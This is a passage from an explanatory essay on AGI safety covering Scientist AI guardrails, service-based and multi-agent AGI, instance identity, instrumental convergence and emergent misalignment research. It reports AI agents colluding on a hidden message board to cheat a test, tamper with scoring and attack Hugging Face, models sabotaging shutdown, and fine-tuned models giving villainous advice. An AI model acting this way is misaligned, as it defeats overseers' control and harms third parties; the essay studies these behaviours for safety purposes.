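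The remaining reason is the preference for short theories. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra instructions, and ten extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. But any good model of a city already has to describe people with plans and secrets, so it would already contain some of the instructions for a hidden agenda, which weakens this reason. Bengio and colleagues say the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

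They also respond to Gwern's argument about learning. Scientist AI could propose experiments by calculating which results would best distinguish between its competing theories. In the bus example, it might suggest counting passengers on routes with no roadworks. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. The system would help choose its data without being rewarded for changing the city. This answers the claim that choosing data requires an agent with goals in the world, but not the claim about cost, because an automated laboratory that runs its own experiments doesn't have to wait for people.

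### A guardrail for other systems

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent that manages traffic wants to close a main road, and its instructions forbid it to endanger residents. The guardrail lists plausible readings of that rule, which might cover only road accidents or might include delays to ambulances. It then estimates the chance that closing the road would break the rule under any of these readings, and blocks the closure if that chance is too high. The agent therefore can't exploit a loophole that exists under only one reading. But the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could mislead it.

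Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the check more exact for the predictor's own answers. They compare the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it stays silent:

increase in risk = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | silence), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent with silence and 1 per cent with the answer, the increase is about 2.3 on a natural log scale. With a limit of 2, the system would stay silent. This rule assumes that silence is safe, which is usually true when somebody asks about explosives. Silence could be the wrong choice for an ambulance dispatcher, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a different rule.

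### Goals, prophecies and wrappers

Training might still produce a predictor with a hidden goal, even if nobody rewards one. The 2026 paper addresses this with a mathematical bound. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many coordinated wrong answers, such as a long series of dangerous actions that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. They then bound the chance that training produces a predictor capable of this:

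P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is simple given its assumptions, so almost everything depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a coordinated pattern of lies would be extremely rare, and that C is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They don't measure either number. R would be very hard to measure for a capable system, because randomly initialised networks almost never predict the world well, which leaves hardly any examples to count. Bengio and colleagues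 also concede that a network could hold beliefs it doesn't express in words, which an auditor reading its explanations would miss.

An honest prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose drivers carry on as normal if the system publishes a 5 per cent chance of a petrol shortage, and the chance is then 5 per cent. If it publishes 90 per cent, they rush to fill their tanks, and the chance becomes 90 per cent. Either forecast would be correct once people read it, so the system can't choose between them by accuracy.

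In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This stops the system from using its forecasts to steer events, but it can make them less useful. A forecast of traffic on a bridge is wrong if it ignores the drivers who will read it and take another route. The 2026 version allows the predictor to consider the effects of publication. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code chooses one by written rules, such as picking the one least likely to cause harm. That choice can still determine what happens, such as whether there is a shortage or a normal week, but auditors can inspect the rules behind it.

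The hardest objection to answer is that users could turn the predictor into an agent. A user could ask what somebody should do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could run this loop continuously. The whole system would then pursue a goal even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger themselves. They propose having a guardrail check the questions and answers, keeping the system secure, and regulating its use, and they say that technical measures alone won't be enough.

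They would also put any actions the system needs, such as searching a database, into separate code that people can audit. This is their main answer to the worry that agents will outcompete predictors, since a predictor inside such a system could still help to get things done. But the safety argument in the 2026 paper covers only the predictor, not agents built on top of it, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Developers have already turned language models into agents because customers wanted agents, and they would have the same reason to turn Scientist AI into one.

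### From proposal to system

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio was "very convinced" that people can build AI without hidden goals. He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

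LawZero's main publication since then is the formal safety argument, which it announced in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). It has also published a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed models' internal activations while the models read a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training, which could let it behave well only then. The experiment didn't test Scientist AI.

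None of these publications presents a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies the requirements for separating claims from facts, but doesn't provide a finished method. The 2025 plan was to start more modestly, with a guardrail made by further training an existing language model to explain and estimate risks. It could be useful much sooner than the full design, but it would start from a model trained to imitate people, which the full design tries to avoid.

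Nobody yet knows whether Scientist AI could predict as well as a language model of similar cost. Part of the safety argument may be easier to test. Bengio and colleagues suggest taking predictors that do equally well on the training objective and checking whether signals available during training, such as the direction of updates to the network, can be used to identify the ones that behave dangerously in some simplified sense. If they can, training could favour the dangerous predictors by accident, and C might be large.

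## Could AGI be a system of many parts with no single self?

Bostrom's tool, oracle, genie and sovereign are all single systems. The city that wants shorter commutes could instead use hundreds of systems. One might forecast demand, another might time the traffic lights, and a third might check the others' work. Together they might be able to run the city's transport, even if no single system could. If a collection like this could do almost any cognitive task, it would satisfy the yardstick claim without an obvious self of the kind the organisation claim describes.

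### Intelligence as a set of services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, developed this idea in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, such as translation, speech recognition and engineering design, and calls the model Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He chose a different word because people who say "AGI" usually mean an agent.

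A fixed list of services wouldn't be general, since people can always ask for something that isn't on it. Drexler therefore includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service interprets the request and asks what the doctors need to know. Others propose designs, collect labelled scans, train several candidates and try to make them fail. Another monitors the chosen candidate in use and reports its mistakes to the developers. None of these services can both build software and read the scans, so the ability to take on new tasks belongs to the whole collection.

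In this model, services typically have limits on what they deliver, what resources they use and how long they take. The scan reader might receive one scan, use ten seconds of computing, return a report and keep nothing. These limits restrict the task but not how much the system can know. A translation service might use deep knowledge of chemistry and history but only translate texts. Drexler argues that if developers optimise such a service for both quality and efficiency, it will have no computation to spare for anything else.

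Drexler expects separate services to design chips, invent training methods and test the results. AI technology could then improve very quickly without any one system modifying itself. In the usual story of how AI might improve itself, one agent rewrites its own program, becomes more intelligent and repeats the process.

### A place for a mind

Drexler thinks researchers have neglected this possibility because they keep imagining a mind, even when they try to avoid human assumptions. Bostrom had warned against humanising superintelligence by pointing to the vast space of possible minds. Drexler replies that minds occupy only a small part of the space of possible intelligent systems. These are some of the differences he lists between evolved and engineered systems:

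| | Evolved | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Distinct organisms | Systems of components |
| How a new one starts | Birth and development | Downloading files |
| Basis for learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
| How knowledge spreads | Teaching and imitation | Copying models |
| Continuous existence | Necessary | Optional |
| Goals in the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

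An animal has one body and one life to lose, and natural selection has shaped its mind around that. Engineers could build an AI system with the same concerns, and the point of the last two rows is only that they don't have to.

Drexler extends the charge of anthropomorphism to the rational agent, the abstract decision-maker of economics and much AI safety theory. A rational agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest expected utility:

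expected utility of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × utility(outcome)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways must choose as if it were maximising a quantity like this. Consistency here means, for example, that if the agent prefers buses to trams and trams to trains, it also prefers buses to trains. Although nothing in the formula looks human, Drexler points out that the model began as an idealised picture of human decision-makers. It leaves out their particular values and weaknesses but still assumes a single mind that considers the options and decides.

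The model's origin doesn't make it wrong. People may have invented numbers to count their animals, but they can count stars with them too. Drexler makes a better argument, that the consistency conditions require very little. A program that never acts, or acts only once, can't be inconsistent. A translation program that always turns the same input into the same output also meets the conditions. So even if every advanced AI were rational in this sense, it wouldn't follow that any of them had plans beyond its current task.

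He adds that a group of rational agents needn't behave like a rational agent. In an old example from voting theory, three planning services rank the options for a new route, and the city chooses between each pair of options by majority vote.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buses | Trams | Trains |
| B | Trams | Trains | Buses |
| C | Trains | Buses | Trams |

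Two services prefer buses to trams, two prefer trams to trains, and two prefer trains to buses. Each service's own preferences are consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe them. The city could end the cycle by letting service A overrule the others, and the group would then choose exactly as A does. Whether a collection of services acts like one agent depends partly on how people connect them.

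### Would one agent do the job better?

Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools also applies to services. An agent that handles a whole job doesn't have to wait for anyone to connect the parts. Passing work between services can also lose information. If each handover preserves 98 per cent of the relevant details, ten handovers preserve about 82 per cent.

Drexler replies that an integrated agent would need the same range of abilities anyway. Separate services let developers test those abilities piece by piece and let customers switch to a rival. He accepts that competition will lead people to give AI control of fast, tactical decisions, as in financial markets or battles. He thinks they have much less reason to give up strategic decisions, where speed matters less, mistakes do more harm, and people have time to judge the AI's advice.

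Events since 2019 have given this view mixed support. One language model can now translate, write programs and summarise contracts, whereas developers could have built a separate network for each service. Drexler can answer that "service" describes what a system does, not how engineers build it, so a single network could provide all the services. That answer is consistent with what he wrote, but it means his model predicts less than it seems to.

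Anthropic's figures on its own research partly fit the model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not choose the problem and take the work through to deployment by itself in any of the areas Anthropic measured. So the company is automating its research task by task, and people still decide what to work on. But the agents doing this work are built on a general model, and they look more like Amodei's smart employees than like narrow services.

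Another objection is that although AI will consist of services, those services will add up to an agent. For example, a planning service with the goal of shorter commutes might call on other services to forecast traffic, hire drivers and change the lights. Together, these services pursue a goal over time, so they are an agent in the usual AI sense.

Drexler concedes that people could combine services into any kind of agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, but he denies that it has to. A city can get a plan from one service and criticism from a competing one, and treating the two as a single agent would hide that option. He also argues that designers can prevent collusion by using fixed functions, which always respond to an input the same way and so can't bargain or adapt to another system's aims. He expects harmful interactions to happen often enough, while they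 are still small, for researchers to learn from them.

In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander (2019) thought services might well be safer and easier to control, but he had reservations, including the risk that people would misuse them. Drexler's defence against collusion also works best for services with fixed functions, but the AI products that companies now sell as agents keep notes, exchange messages and revise their plans, and customers pay for them partly because they adapt.

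### AGI as a state of affairs

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear without anyone setting out to combine the parts. It would be a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but make up for one another's weaknesses. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

Their example is a report on a company's finances. One agent takes the request and divides it up. Another searches for news and official filings, a third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

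A single agent such as OpenAI's Deep Research can now do much of this. Tomašev and colleagues make a better argument based on cost. A company won't pay for the most capable model to sort invoices if a cheaper one is good enough, and a specialised model may remain slightly cheaper even if the best models fall in price. They also expect agents to become easier to combine as shared protocols let them find and use one another's skills. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them stays expensive, but if that becomes almost free, the network's abilities could grow quickly, or even jump when somebody introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

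The agents in a patchwork might be organised like a firm or a market, and this affects whether the patchwork has anything like a self. In a firm, people work to a common plan, so it often makes sense to say that the firm wants to enter a new country. In a market, buyers and sellers follow their own interests and respond to prices. A market can keep a city supplied with bread although nobody in it is trying to feed the city. A patchwork organised like a market could have very general abilities without being an agent.

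Such a system would also be hard to recognise. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. But for thousands of years people have formed groups that outperform any single member, and the network may include people too. Tomašev and colleagues still count a network that includes people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and give people only narrow or physical jobs. That test is sensible for a firm but harder to apply to a market, where nobody sets the objectives for the whole.

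Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, because great increases in intelligence have always been social. Among primates, they say, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations, and writing let institutions do things that their members didn't understand. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain, for example, didn't need to know what the accounts did for the economy. They expect the next increase to come from billions of people interacting with far more AI agents.

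This history is a weaker guide to AI than it first appears, because apes can't join their brains or copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. They had to cooperate to combine what they knew, whereas engineers can also build a larger network. Engineers may still prefer a society of agents, but the history of primates doesn't show that they need one.

Evans and colleagues also have evidence from inside single models. In an earlier study, they examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out a line of thought before they answer. They found that this reasoning often takes the form of a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this kind of debate affected accuracy on hard problems. Models' reasoning also became more conversational when training rewarded only correct answers.

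This is good evidence that argument helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that the model contains several selves. A woman who argues with herself about whether to move house is still one person, and Evans and colleagues themselves say that reasoning can be social within a single mind.

Their account of copying raises a harder problem, because the number of agents may change during a task. An agent with a difficult task can start copies of itself, give each copy part of the work, and combine the results. The copies can start copies of their own, so the number may grow as the problem gets harder and shrink when the agents solve it.

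### Who is on the other end?

Even in an ordinary chat, it is unclear what the user is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers. The first is the model, which is the trained network in general, wherever it runs. The second is a hardware instance, a copy on particular machines. The third is a virtual instance, a copy running for a particular purpose, whichever machines do the computing. The fourth is a thread, which is one conversation with its own memory.

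The podcast *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* gives Chalmers's view that AI no longer fits the old picture of one self-contained machine, because language models run on distributed cloud computers. A user might get one reply from a server in Ireland and the next from one in Ohio without noticing, and each server might be handling other people's conversations at the same time. Similarly, an online document stays the same document when the company hosting it moves it to another machine.

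Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which roughly means that it behaves as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it really has a mind. In the abstract for a lecture on the subject, he compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which each office worker has one body but two separate sets of memories, one for work and one for home.

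Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. The "quasi" terms do set that question aside, but one can ask which conversation made a promise without first settling whether anything in it is conscious. A more practical difficulty is that conversations have no fixed boundaries. A harness can carry notes from one chat to the next, and a user can return to an earlier message and take the conversation in a new direction. A single conversation can also contain several characters, as Lu and colleagues' work on drifting personas showed.

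Suppose a retailer needs to review 1,000 contracts. At nine o'clock it starts 1,000 copies of one model, one for each contract. All the copies have the same polite, careful persona and the same instruction to accept any contract of up to ten years. At noon a manager tells 500 of them to reject any contract longer than five years. At five o'clock the software running the copies merges their notes into one file, shuts them all down, and starts a new copy with the file as its memory.

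| What counts as the individual | At 9 a.m. | At 1 p.m. | At 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Instance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1, newly started |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1, with 1,000 pasts |
| Persona | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits the most useful fact about the afternoon, which is that the reviewers are following two different rules. To predict what will happen to a seven-year contract, the manager has to know which rule its reviewer is following. She can't tell which from the reviewers' weights or character, because these are the same for all of them.

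In the evening, the merged file shows that the reviewers accepted some seven-year contracts and rejected others. If one person had written the file, we might think she had changed her mind, but no reviewer did. The new copy can make sense of the decisions if each note includes the rule behind it, but may be badly confused if the harness has removed the rules. The new copy might also say "I accepted this contract," which is arguably true if memory defines the individual, but false if each running copy is a separate individual.

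The retailer doesn't need one correct count of its AI reviewers, because different problems involve different parts of the system. If all the reviewers misread the same clause, developers may have to retrain the weights. If a supplier asks who promised a reply by Friday, someone has to find the conversation. To stop the work, the retailer must stop every instance. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raised this last problem, warning that copies of an agent on other machines might keep running after somebody shut down the original. A single human employee learns the job, makes the promise and can stop working. Copying a model divides these roles among the weights, separate conversations and running instances, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" would have millions of those instances.

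### The attack on Hugging Face

Companies already run so many agents that the choice of unit matters. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as over 30,000. Counting sets of model weights instead of agents would presumably give a far smaller number. Anthropic also uses more than one unit in its monitoring. One monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. Another reviews transcripts afterwards, partly to find behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, which a check on individual actions could miss.

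An example of such behaviour occurred in July 2026, when AI agents taking part in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate computing environment, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack grew out of this effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

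Some of the evidence could support describing the group as one agent. A single internal OpenAI model was behind most of the activity. One agent took over material from the agent that started the board and directed a significant share of the work on cheating. Other agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the group could learn how the test was scored. That behaviour makes more sense as a contribution to a shared project than as an individual's attempt to complete its own task.

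Other details fit "many agents" better. About 500 of those on the board didn't join the attack, and those that did gave different reasons. Most often they wanted to learn about the scoring so they could trick or tamper with it, but some were looking for answers to particular tasks or for shared resources. They had different budgets and had to recruit one another by message. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity, so the agents didn't all have the same weights.

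"Many agents" is the best short description of who took part, because it allows for the agents that stayed out. But to explain how they achieved so much together, an investigator has to look at a system that includes the message board, the shared discoveries and the test that made cheating worthwhile. The case for "one agent" is strongest for the smaller groups that worked under a coordinator, and weak for the 1,200 as a whole. This judgement rests on a limited record, since OpenAI and the investigators agreed on a narrow scope and nearly all the data came from one week.

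The incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim that fixed functions can't collude, because these agents could adapt and had found a way to communicate. It does show how fast collusion can develop without those limits, as more than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. The incident also differs from the financial report that Tomašev and colleagues describe, where the agents had complementary skills. Most of the agents in the attack ran on the same model and could mainly offer one another what each had already discovered.

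METR has since proposed questions for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder, they cover how "the agent's" reasoning changed during an incident and whether different instances of a model colluded. Investigators need to ask about both. Instances that pass messages may be colluding, but instances with the same weights can also reach the same plan separately, because they tend to respond to the same situation in similar ways. Closing a message board would stop them from sharing discoveries, but many could still arrive at the same bad idea independently.

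## Would a human-like AGI be safer?

Instances with the same weights tend to respond alike, so the kind of mind they share matters a great deal. Some researchers want that mind to be as human as possible, because people have long practice in understanding, teaching and restraining one another. Others think the resemblance would mislead people or add new dangers. In this debate, "human-like" can mean having brain-like machinery, human motives or a human-sounding character, and an argument about one of these often fails for the others.

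### The case for familiar minds

An AI designed from first principles would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could improve its own design. In *Minds Like Ours*, a talk on AI risk, Shanahan describes the alternative of deliberately making AI human-like, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain. But he warns that an artefact capable of empathy might also be capable of suffering, and asks whether anyone really wants to create one.

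Being human-like helps because instructions leave so much out. If a manager tells a new assistant to stop customers complaining about late deliveries, the assistant knows not to disconnect the telephone. A machine that shared enough of the assistant's background and motives would know this too. It might also learn from praise, example and explanation, as children do. When it went wrong, people would have a fair idea why.

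Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, co-wrote a 2017 paper that made this kind of case for AGI that imitates the brain's essential computations. The paper suggested that such a system might not develop intelligence without the drives that make people seek company, and that designers might also be able to use those drives to make it friendly. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, Herd still accepts much of that reasoning but not its rather optimistic conclusions.

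He now values the comparison with people mostly as a warning. People pursue goals, understand their own situation, deceive one another, and can be dangerous in proportion to their abilities. Readers who think of AI as a better search engine won't expect any of this from it, but they would if they imagined a very capable stranger instead.

Herd even leans weakly towards spreading human-like agents while they are still too limited to take over, because he thinks their strange behaviour would alarm the public in time. A reader replied that some people already fall in love with chatbots, and that more human-like ones could make them less worried. Herd agrees that reactions will vary. His plan depends on alarm outweighing reassurance, and so far there is little evidence either way.

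Describing AI in human terms can also overstate what an experiment found. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. Later investigators traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Gupta and colleagues also examined a benchmark for deception and found that 18 per cent of its scenarios lacked the true answer, which is needed to tell whether a model is lying. They accept words like "deception" but want researchers to support them with stronger evidence. Knowing what people are capable of is a good way to decide what to test an AI for, but researchers still have to run the tests.

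### Minds without human motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people misjudge AI by asking what they would want in its place. He illustrates this with old science fiction magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. People similarly expect an AI to resent its servitude or feel grateful to its makers. Both feelings depend on particular features of human psychology, and possible minds vary far more than human minds do.

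This is a sound warning against assuming that an AI has human motives, but it doesn't show that no AI will have them. Engineers train language models on human writing, which makes some human traits much more likely than they would be in a mind chosen at random from all the possible ones.

Brain-like learning wouldn't guarantee human motives either. Herd credits Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, with the most complete presentation of this problem. In a simple version of the argument, the brain combines a powerful general learning process with innate rewards shaped by evolution. People learn how to get food, friends or revenge, but they want these things because of the innate rewards. An engineer who copied only the learning process would have to supply some other reward, such as profit or a high test score. The system might then learn as quickly as a child and understand pity without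 feeling any.

Some people have very weak prosocial feelings but are still clever and competent, so even a human brain can be intelligent without being kind.

A possible reply is that many social feelings don't need their own innate circuits. Guilt, for example, might be ordinary regret in somebody who cares about other people. Designers would then have fewer mechanisms to copy, perhaps only some form of empathy, but they would still have to direct it at the right targets. A system that developed among other AIs might feel empathy for them and not for us.

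Language models don't fit this argument neatly, because they learn from text by people who had the full set of human motives. They can reproduce kind behaviour without having whatever makes people kind. It is unclear how well that behaviour holds up when something in training or deployment encourages unkind behaviour.

### Harder to check

A system that understands people well may be harder for people to check. Suppose the city with £200 million to spend on transport asks an AI for a new network, and its planners judge the result. Suppose also that one in ten of the designs the AI might propose is good, and that the planners approve 90 per cent of good designs. If the AI knows about roads and buses but nothing about planners, they might approve only 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design then has an even chance of being good:

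0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the AI has learned what planners like to see, they might approve 60 per cent of its bad designs. The chance that an approved design is good then falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 per cent. An AI that understands commuters would probably also produce more good designs, so the city might still prefer it. But the planners' approval would be weaker evidence that any given design is good.

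Bugs can also do more harm in a system that has learned what people value. While OpenAI was using human ratings to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose. The same bug in a program trained to solve abstract puzzles would only have made it solve them badly.

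These are reasons to build some systems that know little about people, perhaps by training them in artificial worlds. But such systems would struggle to work out what their users wanted, since most requests rely on unstated human preferences. They would also have to be trained without human writing.

### The anthropomorphic AI dilemma

Designers may face a problem whether or not an AGI is human-like, which is sometimes called the anthropomorphic AI dilemma. If an AI with general human-level ability works internally as people do, engineers can probably make it much more capable very quickly. If it doesn't, people can't use their knowledge of themselves to understand what it is trying to do. Working as people do means sharing the processes behind human ability, most of which nobody yet understands, rather than traits like getting angry or being slow at arithmetic.

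A human mind could gain a lot by running on a computer. Engineers could give it more memory and copy one mathematician's productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds. It could also learn from projects that last longer than a human career. Its abilities might then grow so fast that people would have little time to correct mistakes.

But most of these advantages come from being software. Engineers can copy a completely alien program just as easily. Ten thousand human-like scientists would also still have to wait for their experiments to finish. More seriously, a human-like AGI might not stay human-like as it improved. A mind that had lived for a thousand years and could share memories with ten thousand copies would no longer be very familiar, so the safety benefit of familiarity could fade as the system became more powerful.

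According to the argument about unlikeness, people understand one another by drawing on their own experience. Someone who sees a neighbour running towards a bus stop knows what he is doing because she has run for buses herself. If an AI's thoughts are unlike any of hers, she can only look for patterns in its behaviour, and those patterns may not hold in a new situation. This is a serious problem if the AI keeps learning and acts widely in the world.

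An AGI's unfamiliarity is a smaller problem where people can check its work without understanding how it thinks. A computer can verify a formal proof regardless of what produced it, and giving a service a fixed task and budget limits the harm from a misunderstanding. Researchers can also study unfamiliar machinery directly, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped concepts inside Claude. However, finding a single concept is much easier than finding a long-term plan.

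So each side of the dilemma can be avoided, but language models could have both problems at once. Developers can copy them freely, and people only partly understand the mechanisms that produce their human-sounding characters. The familiar voice might even make users overconfident about what the system will do in situations that are new to it.

### Different goals, the same means

An AI could resist being switched off without having human feelings. Suppose a system has to meet a target by the end of the year, will certainly succeed if it keeps running, and has a 10 per cent chance of being switched off first. Disabling the off switch would raise its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, whether the target is to fill a warehouse, prove a theorem or breed a blue rose. Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with most goals. This tendency for the same means to be useful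 for very different goals is called instrumental convergence.

The calculation requires a system that chooses actions for their later effects, can reach the switch and knows what it does. It doesn't require fear of death, ambition or any other human motive. A translation service that handles one text and keeps nothing has no future to preserve itself for. This is also why the designers of Scientist AI want a predictor that doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

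The system's values can change the result. Suppose meeting the target is worth 1 to the system and overriding its owner reduces that value by c. The system then gains by disabling the switch only if 1 − c is greater than 0.9, so c must be less than 0.1. Something like a human conscience could make c large enough to outweigh the incentive to disable the switch. That incentive doesn't come from human likeness, but a human-like wish to survive for its own sake could strengthen it.

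Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, thinks that any AGI will have its own drives, the most basic being self-preservation. He models general intelligence on animals and defines it as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment for its own benefit in almost any situation it meets. He argues that even a robot attendant in a nursing home would need autonomy, self-motivation and lifelong learning to be useful, and that these abilities would also let it deceive or disobey. He concludes that people should settle for "bounded alignment", behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as they do with well-behaved people and trained animals.

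Minai is right that abilities can serve bad ends as well as good ones. But his conclusion that the agent would seek to preserve itself comes partly from his definition, which already assumes that the agent acts for itself. A nursing robot has to avoid falling downstairs, but it can do that without caring whether it is replaced next year.

His standard is also lower than it sounds for a system that runs as many copies. A person who behaves unacceptably on one day in 10,000 does so about once in 27 years. Among a million instances with the same record, about 100 would behave unacceptably every day.

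How to prevent a model from resisting shutdown depends on whether its self-preservation is calculated or imitated. It might resist because that helps with its task, or because it has learned to play a character who fears death. Changing the character might help only in the second case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to learn how their test was scored, so their attack looks more like a means to an end than a reaction to fear of death.

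### From insecure code to a villain

Betley and colleagues first demonstrated emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security flaws. Its answers then included malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and claims that AI should enslave humans. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports a rate of about 20 per cent for such answers, up from zero before the fine-tuning.

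Flawed code alone didn't cause the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it didn't appear with secure code, or with insecure code that the training data presented as educational. Someone who secretly puts a flaw in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but someone who writes the same flaw for a security class isn't. The persona selection model would predict this difference.

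In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the untrustworthy character inside the network. They first showed that training on data other than code could also cause broad misalignment. They collected 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in each field produced broad misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

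Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Of the 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. When the team rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

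The damage was easy to repair. Training on secure code reduced the misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps of four examples each. Training on good health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, even though the original problem was in code. The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the team's tests found any misaligned answers.

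Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such characters come from. They found similar features in four open models. In one, Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 per cent at most after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated these features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, and they often came from fan pages about fictional characters or from opinionated blogs. The models' developers haven't published their training data, so the search can identify the kind of text that may have formed the features, but not which documents did.

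Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment. But when Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents, training on those led to misaligned answers up to about 10 per cent of the time. One of their interpretations is that the network already learned the villain character in pretraining, and fine-tuning connects that character to the assistant role.

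Other researchers doubt that the effect is as general as it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested, both very large, showed it consistently. The misalignment tended to appear after a model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven cases where it occurred, they could avoid it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They also point out that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

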